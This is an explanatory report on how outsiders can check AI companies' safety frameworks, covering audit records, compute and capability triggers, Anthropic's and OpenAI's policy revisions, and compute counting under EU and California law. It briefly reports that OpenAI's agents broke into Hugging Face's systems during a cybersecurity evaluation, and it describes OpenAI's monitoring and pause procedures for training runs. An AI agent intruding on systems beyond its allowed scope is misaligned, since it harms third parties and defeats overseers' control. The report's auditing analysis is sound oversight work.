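# Checking AI companies' safety frameworks: observing and attributing training compute and deployment

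## What a safety framework commits a company to, and what it takes to check it

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research non-profit METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The documents differ a good deal, but all twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model, and nine set conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

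Many of the promises are conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that, ideally, once a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a set level too. OpenAI, for example, classes a model's capability as "High" if the model could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. In the version of its framework that METR excerpted, the company undertakes not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks.

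*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework would contain the risk. In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether the company did what its own framework says, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. Compliance can be harder to establish than it sounds, because the people who carry out a framework know far more about what happened than anyone else does. Homewood and colleagues point out that those who know less include the company's own board and senior managers, as well as governments, customers and rival developers.

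### How the frameworks arose

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI adopted its own later that year. Google DeepMind had followed by the time of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that sixteen companies had agreed at the summit to publish frameworks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. These steps were all voluntary, but legislators then built on them. The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 under which signatories supply their frameworks to its AI Office, California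 passed a law that September requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York enacted a related law in December.

Companies keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them dated February 2026 or later. Version 3.0, the first of those five, dropped the company's commitment to pause development when its safeguards fell behind. Anyone checking a decision must therefore first find out which version was in force when the decision was made.

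### Building a model and putting it to use

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. This work runs on specialised chips, and the amount of it is called compute. Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and ten thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in a hundred days. Training compute is the total FLOP a company uses to produce a model. The figure means little unless the company states what it includes, because companies may or may not count failed runs and preliminary experiments.

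Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text and the training software corrects the weights after each error. Reinforcement learning commonly comes later. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A single product name may cover a series of checkpoints, some more capable than others.

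Deploying a model means making it available for use. External deployment makes it available to people outside the company, while internal deployment is use within the company that built it, including use before a public release or without one. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains, outsiders can learn about a publicly released model whatever the company chooses to disclose, because users report problems, researchers probe the model, and journalists write about it. Internal use produces no such signals. It can also be riskier, because staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and an internal system may have permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to launch training runs.

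To check the right date, a reviewer needs to know what counts as deployment, since employees may use a model for a month or more before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would count that as deployment if the use was direct and economically relevant. OpenAI's framework requires security controls while a "High" model is still in development, but it extends the full safeguard requirement to development only at the higher "Critical" level, regardless of release plans. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all.

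### Five links and the records they leave

Even a simple commitment involves five events in sequence: someone measures the model, the result meets a trigger, someone with authority decides what follows, engineers apply the safeguard, and people use the model. A trigger is the event or measured value at which the framework requires a test, a safeguard, a report or a halt. Each of the five events should leave a record.

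| Link | Record | What it should contain | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Job logs | Which training or testing job ran, on which chips, when and for how long | The team that runs the computing cluster; a cloud provider too, if the company rents its chips |
| Trigger | Test reports | The method, the checkpoint, the scores, and how they compare with the threshold | The company's evaluation team; outside testers for their own tests |
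| Decision | Sign-offs | Who approved what, on what evidence, and on which day | Executives, the safety committee, the board |
| Safeguard | Release records | Which checkpoint went into service, and with which filters and access limits | Engineering and product teams |
| Use | Activity logs | Requests, outputs and actions, by account and time | The team that operates the service; customers for their own traffic |

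These are ordinary business records. The catalogue of audit evidence in Brundage and colleagues lists evidence for every row: compute allocation logs, evaluation results with their prompts and scoring rules, approval emails and board minutes, checkpoint histories, and system logs. The order of the dates matters as much as the documents. If the company added the filters two weeks after the launch, it broke its promise, even if the filters were good and the paperwork was honest.

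How hard the first two links are to check depends on the kind of trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares the main kinds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute, which is fairly easy to measure. But it is a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less compute and a large model may turn out harmless. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which would be the most direct approach if anyone could estimate those numbers reliably for AI. Most frameworks instead use a capability threshold, which a model crosses when it can do some specified dangerous thing. A checker then has to rely on tests and on someone's judgement of whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the capability.

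Compute still matters when a framework defines its thresholds by capability. The Frontier Model Forum accepts it as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. A full account of chip time might also reveal a model that nobody mentioned, whereas a test report can cover only the models that somebody chose to test.

People inside the company create almost every record in the table, so a cloud provider's invoice or an outside tester's report is valuable partly because the company did not write it. Advance notice can also help. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists facts that a company could give to the public or to trusted partners before a large training run, including the expected start and end dates, compute in FLOP and level of capability. The company would still be the source, but it would have committed to figures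 before it knew how the run would turn out, and a reviewer could later compare them with the job logs.

### When a record is good enough

Suppose a company gives a reviewer a test report, dated 3 March, in which its new model falls short of the trigger for extra safeguards. Judging by the report, the company kept its promise when it released the model on 1 April without them.

The reviewer will first want to see the log of the test. Observability means that a checker can see a record of the facts that determine whether the company kept its commitment. Here, a log exists and the company lets the reviewer open it. Many other relevant facts are not observable. An executive may approve a release in a conversation that nobody writes down, or the company may keep a log but decline to show it.

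The log must also show which model the testers tested, down to the checkpoint. Attribution means linking a recorded quantity or action to a particular model, checkpoint, team or decision. If the company continued reinforcement learning after 3 March and released a later checkpoint under the same product name, the report is genuine, but the reviewer still doesn't know much about what customers received. For audits that last several months, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of the models they examine, to confirm that the company is running those same models in service.

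Completeness is harder to check. A complete record is accurate and also contains every run, deployment or action it should. Suppose the reviewer has accurate logs for forty training runs, each tied to the right checkpoint. Those logs can't show whether there was a forty-first run. That evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as an inventory of all the company's chips and the hours they ran, a cloud provider's bill, or an employee who decides to talk.

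Brundage and colleagues treat this "completeness problem" as the core difficulty of high-assurance auditing. They propose four levels of audit. The lowest lasts a few weeks or months and relies mainly on querying the model through its software interface. The next takes months, extends interviews from a few key staff to people across several functions, and adds compute records and samples of the training logs. They say neither level could detect an undisclosed training run. They expect auditors to gain that ability only at the third level, a multi-year engagement with thorough compute accounting, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026.

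How much a missing record matters depends on the commitment. If a company says that it tested a particular model before release, one sound record, properly attributed, may be enough. If it says that it trained nothing above a certain size, or that it stopped training for a month, a single unrecorded run can make the statement false, so the reviewer needs a record of every run. The commitment about safeguards falls in between. A reviewer can confirm it for one model and one launch, but to confirm it for the whole company, they would need to know about every model that crossed the threshold, including any that only employees used.

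The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted in principle that outsiders have a role in checking compliance. The text, in AGORA's unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. It also asks each company to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in assessing whether the company adheres to its framework. But a company may withhold details from the public if disclosing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share more detail with "trusted actors", such as its home government.

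People outside the company have very different levels of access. A member of the public can read the published reports and learn what they can from querying the released model. A contracted reviewer sees what the contract allows, while a regulator can demand any information it is legally entitled to. The question for each of them is which of the five links they can verify today.

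## Turning the written commitments into checkable claims

Nobody can verify a commitment without first working out what would count as a breach. The frameworks seldom make this easy, because one paragraph may mix a firm promise with a hope, and a company can break only the promise. For each clause, an auditor therefore writes down the quantity it depends on, the trigger, the deadline, the record that would prove compliance, and the discretion the company has kept.

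### Reading a clause as an auditor

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. For models that only employees use, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. This commitment covers the risks that a model sabotages important work or automates so much research that AI progress speeds up sharply.

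Anyone can see when Anthropic publishes the analysis, but the 30 days run from when it makes its determination, and the clause sets no deadline for that. Suppose employees begin using a model on 1 May, Anthropic concludes on 20 June that the risks are significantly greater, and it publishes the analysis on 19 July. It would meet the deadline despite publishing eleven weeks after the first use. An auditor should ask for the dates of first use and of the determination, and for whatever staff learned about the model in between.

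The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It requires safeguards during the development of "Critical" models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, in cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first applied the label in 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached this level and confirmed the designation on 1 September. Some Astra training was running in mid-August, so an auditor would have to decide whether the duty began on 7 August or 1 September.

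Auditors would then have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the discussion site GreaterWrong, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An auditor can still confirm that a particular safeguard was running on a particular day, but has no standard for judging whether it was sufficient.

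OpenAI has made more precise promises outside the framework. In the August post, it describes a monitoring system for training and test runs in which a model uses tools. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Each of these steps should leave a timestamp. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) of the activity it covers. An auditor could use this estimate as a rough cross-check. If the monitors added only 2%, either they needed unusually little compute for that kind of work or they were not watching everything. OpenAI warns that the overhead varies a good deal between workloads, so a low figure would be a reason to ask about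 coverage but would not show that monitoring was incomplete.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4: greater risk from an internal model | OpenAI, version 2: a "Critical" model | OpenAI, August 2026 post: security alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Risk, compared with models already analysed in public | Capability, judged from tests and other evidence | Minutes since the alert |
| Trigger | Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly greater | OpenAI determines that the model meets the definition | The monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical boundary |
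| Deadline | 30 days after the determination | Safeguards in place during development | 30 minutes to rule out a real violation, or pause |
| Record | Dates of first use and determination; the published analysis | Test reports; the dated designation; safeguards active in each run | Alert, paging and job logs |
| Discretion | When to make the determination; what "significantly" means | What evidence is enough; how much risk may remain | Which models the rule covers; what counts as a likely violation |

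Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They raise the same question of who decides that a model has reached one, and when.

### How compute triggers came and went

Early frameworks were meant to reduce this discretion by specifying when a company had to test. Anthropic's framework used effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over a reference model. Under the October 2024 version, the company had to conduct a comprehensive assessment after effective compute increased fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other work after pretraining.

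Commentators usually give the trigger for a new assessment as a twofold increase in effective compute in OpenAI's first framework and a sixfold increase in Google DeepMind's. While effective compute grows a hundredfold, a twofold trigger requires six assessments, a fourfold trigger three and a sixfold trigger two. An auditor should take each figure from the original text, because similar figures had different purposes. Anthropic's first policy also contained a sixfold figure, but it was a safety buffer, the margin the company wanted between its current model and a dangerous level of capability.

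A numerical trigger still leaves room for judgement. Suppose Anthropic last assessed a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and its new model takes 2.5 × 10^25. If the engineers estimate that their new methods are 1.6 times as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold and a new assessment is due. If they estimate 1.5 times, it has grown 3.75-fold and they can continue without one. Nobody outside the company could check the compute figure or the efficiency estimate, because Anthropic held the records behind both.

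The time limit was easier to check. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that in 2024 it completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval then in force. It also admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The delay did no obvious harm, and Anthropic argues that it produced better tests. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, which is a fair reason. But the delay could be identified as a missed deadline only because the policy specified an interval, which a commitment to "regular testing" would not have done.

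Version 3 replaced this cadence with a publication schedule. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Between reports, it must separately analyse the internal models described above and any model it releases that it determines to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The schedule is much easier for outsiders to check, because they only need to see whether each report appears on time. But a model that grew quickly between two reports is now harder to detect, because no amount of compute obliges Anthropic to test it. The requirement instead depends on Anthropic judging that the model is significantly more capable, presumably after testing it.

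OpenAI moved towards testing for capability regardless of how it was achieved. The company argued in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its testing had to keep pace with improvements that came without major new training runs, which a trigger based on training compute can miss. But capability is harder to audit, because a twofold increase in training compute shows up in the job logs, while a gain in capability is recorded only if somebody measures it.

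Compute thresholds still appear in legal compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to address its legal duties, depends on compute thresholds set by law, and it notes that the Preparedness Framework does not. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. An auditor may therefore need the compute figure to establish which models a law covers, even when the company's voluntary policy no longer uses it.

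A measured trigger may return. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become before safeguards catch up, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they suggested basing common thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and partly on other tests. They gave no threshold values.

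Perplexity has a clear advantage over effective compute because an outsider with access to the checkpoint and a set of test texts can remeasure it without trusting anyone's estimate of algorithmic progress. The texts would have to be secret, because a model is better at predicting passages it saw in training, and companies would have to agree on how to compare models that split text into different fragments. Reinforcement learning is a more serious difficulty because it can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. This is presumably one reason the proposal includes other evaluations.

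### What Anthropic's version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the public commitment that had opened Version 2.2 (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This attracted more attention than the end of the compute trigger the same day. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

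Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The unconditional part includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger security, roughly enough to stop a state from stealing the model's weights, is now a recommendation to the industry.

In an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for cases where every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. To check either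 promise, an auditor would need a record of what Anthropic believed about its rivals at the time. Without that record, a violation would be hard to detect. Since version 3.1, the policy has also made explicit that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but an auditor can't test this provision because it doesn't require Anthropic to do anything.

Risk Reports are meant to make up for some of the loss. Each one covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk, and why. It must also review decisions it made between reports to use such internal models.

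A Risk Report gives an auditor more claims to check. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one, it commits either to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. If engineers later switch off a filter described in a report, that is not itself a breach, but failing to disclose the change in a later report probably would be if the change was "noteworthy".

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic will grade its own progress and keep old versions online, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Readers can compare successive roadmaps to see which goals have disappeared,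 but they cannot tell from the roadmap whether a completed internal report was any good.

Outside review is compulsory only when the Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body in Anthropic's governance) can each decide that the omissions are that extensive. Since version 3.2, the Trust has also been able to request a review even if neither condition is met.

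The first condition is very demanding. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate and finds it plausible that automated research is substantially responsible. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. Version 3.4 clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the definition twice since February.

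Once a review begins, its terms are much easier to check. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic separately promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This compliance review does not cover the substance of the company's decisions.

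### The case for and against the change

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the update at first. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. In their view, a pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they thought these companies might now weaken their own without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on other companies, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

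Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Keeping the pledge and using this clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one of the old thresholds, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred an open account of the constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they valued the new information about internal models. Their main reservation was that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge whether it had met them.

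The old pledge was stronger, but an outsider would have struggled to prove a breach, because the test was whether risk was "acceptable" and Anthropic could have used the escape clause as a defence. Several of the new duties come with dates and documents, so an outsider can tell if Anthropic misses them. But Anthropic can now publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and still be in full compliance. For anyone who wants a framework to require a halt, easier checking does little to make up for that.

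### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI is changing its Preparedness Framework too. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI itself said that day that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment.

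By the end of November OpenAI had described much of the new practice in blog posts, apparently without issuing a new version of the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

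OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is firmer. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An auditor can therefore check whether every model in internal use has a review dated before that use began. But the post says only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, so a missing review by that group would not show that OpenAI had broken its commitment.

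Someone checking an OpenAI decision from November 2026 therefore has a framework from April 2025 and several later posts that are stricter in places. In the framework, OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Whether the later posts count as commitments could matter legally, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what constitutes a violation. A cautious checker would treat each post as evidence of what OpenAI intended on that date and ask the company in writing which practices it regards as binding.

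### What twelve frameworks scored, and what the scores leave out

Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, and treats risks, and how it governs the process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning, and a suggested improvement, so readers can see where they disagree.

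Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. As an easier benchmark, the researchers calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this composite company was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Companies also have the least excuse in governance, since appointing a risk officer or an auditor doesn't require new science.

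On internal audit, seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. On external audit, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% and Anthropic scored 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own learning than for holding it to account.

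A high score is not evidence of good conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, that they assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that the scoring involved judgement. G42 scored 90% for what it wrote about external audit, but an auditor would need the engagement letter and the finished report to confirm that an audit had taken place. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices and a thin public document will score badly.

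The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which was in force when the study appeared in December 2025 and has since been rewritten. Version 3.4 keeps the responsible officer and the annual outside review of procedure, which should help its governance score. But it no longer lists the safeguards required at higher levels of capability, and companies earn credit under the study's criteria for specifying those in advance. The old total is therefore not a reliable assessment of version 3.4. OpenAI's version 2 predates the study and is apparently still current, so its score still fairly describes the framework, though not the practices OpenAI has announced since August.

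## Counting training compute and attributing it to a model

Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped compute triggers from their safety frameworks, but California and the European Union still use training compute to decide which models their laws cover. Auditors also need the figure to check decisions companies made under older frameworks. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended such thresholds partly because developers can measure compute early in a model's life and outsiders can verify it. In practice, the figure is less reliable. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, found no standard method that covers different model designs and training methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre.

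### Two ways to count

An engineer can estimate the compute from the model itself. The model's weights are also called parameters, and the training text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the software runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more. Training compute C is therefore roughly:

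C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula 6PD estimates training compute in FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a hypothetical model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 2.5 × 10^13 tokens of pretraining text, it gives 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for some large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so the engineer has to use that smaller number. If the invented model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its pretraining would have taken only about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others around it, which can become significant when the texts are very long.

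The other method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. If the company ran 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 70 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 1.5 times the first estimate.

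Utilisation is usually the least reliable of the four inputs, because the others come from purchase records, data sheets and job logs. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), it can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have matched them. The compute estimate can therefore depend heavily on the utilisation figure chosen. In one worked example in its guidelines, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 chip-hours of training, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To use that much compute under the first formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's examples. Perhaps the real utilisation was far lower, or the chip-hours covered more than the final training run. The discrepancy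 matters little in a worked example, but an auditor who found one like it would have to resolve it.

Utilisation can also mean two things. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, so the chips do some operations twice. Hardware utilisation includes these repeated operations, while model utilisation leaves them out. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the invented pretraining run comes to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP in the hardware count. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated operations. The 40% in the invented case is model utilisation, so repeated operations don't explain why the two estimates differ.

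### The gap is work that somebody has to attribute

Both estimates can be right, because the first covers only pretraining and the second covers everything the chips did in those 70 days. The auditor has yet to identify the work that makes up the difference of about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the auditor finds in the job logs that 2.0 × 10^25 went to reinforcement learning, 1.6 × 10^25 to an earlier, abandoned pretraining run, 0.7 × 10^25 to small experiments, and 0.3 × 10^25 to evaluations.

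Whether the model passes 10^26 now depends on which of these the company has to count. Pretraining and reinforcement learning add up to 9.5 × 10^25, just below that level. Including the abandoned run brings the total to 1.11 × 10^26.

Counting an abandoned run would seem harsh if its results were discarded, but if the engineers started the final run from one of its checkpoints, part of its work is in the finished model. The European Commission tells developers to count the compute used to produce any existing weights that they build into a new model, including weights they use as a starting point. The same approach would make sense in California. Whether the model is above or below the threshold could therefore depend on a single log entry recording which checkpoint the final run started from.

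### What the law counts

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm summary, says the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. The invented model's reinforcement learning therefore clearly counts. It is less clear whether compute used to generate training data or for an abandoned run counts. A developer could reasonably argue for leaving out experiments and evaluations, since they are neither the original run nor modifications to the model.

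A model just below the training compute threshold isn't necessarily safe. The California Legislature accepted in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might need to pass further laws.

The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have capabilities that match the most advanced models, and its developer takes on extra duties. The European Commission explains how to count compute in more detail than California does. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They can leave out diagnostic work, such as evaluations, and research that improved the model only by teaching people something, such as an experiment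 that led to a more efficient training method. If the engineers threw away the abandoned run, the invented model's total under these rules is 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than nine times the threshold.

Developers may use either formula, or another method, as long as they judge the true figure to be within 30% of the one they report. They report it to two significant figures and document their assumptions. An estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 is below the threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 within the permitted error. The same problem arises for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold, so an auditor should check those estimates more closely. In the invented case, the lower count is 38% below the higher one, which is outside the permitted error.

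The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer would need a good reason to count compute differently.

The EU's threshold may change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because the current level captures too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the current threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. If the EU adopted 10^26, how it treats abandoned runs would matter as much as it does in California.

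### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission has a separate rule for a company that modifies another company's model. As a rough test, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the company that made it becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on its own legal duties. For the invented model, a third is about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

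Suppose a second company uses 3.0 × 10^25 operations for further reinforcement learning. That amount falls just short of the European test. In California, the original and later training count together. The total is 1.25 × 10^26 operations, which puts the modified model above the threshold, but which company must then comply is a separate legal question.

If the second company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold. For a model already classed as posing systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of the invented model's real figure is nearly ten times higher. The original developer can therefore change another company's legal position by telling it how much compute was used to train the model.

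The Commission made the test relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. It expects that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. Regulators care about how much the model has changed, and compute is only a proxy for that. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a companion to the study by Erben and colleagues, considers measuring the change directly by comparing what the original and modified models can do or how they answer the same questions. That would catch a small modification with a large effect, but someone would have to test both versions.

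None of this applies when the original developer does the work. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the large pretraining run, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer whose model is below the threshold at release must therefore keep counting the compute it spends on that model.

### Hard cases

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. If the public can't access this text, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including text the developer discarded. Generating the text can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a developer that keeps one token in ten uses about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept. Training on that token takes about six, assuming the two models are the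 same size. An auditor who applied the 6 × P × D formula to the final training set would miss most of the compute in this example.

**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose the student has 10^11 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens that the invented model wrote. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text takes 10^25, so the total is 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. But the Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. If the developer published the training text, the student's total would fall to 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, although its capabilities would not change.

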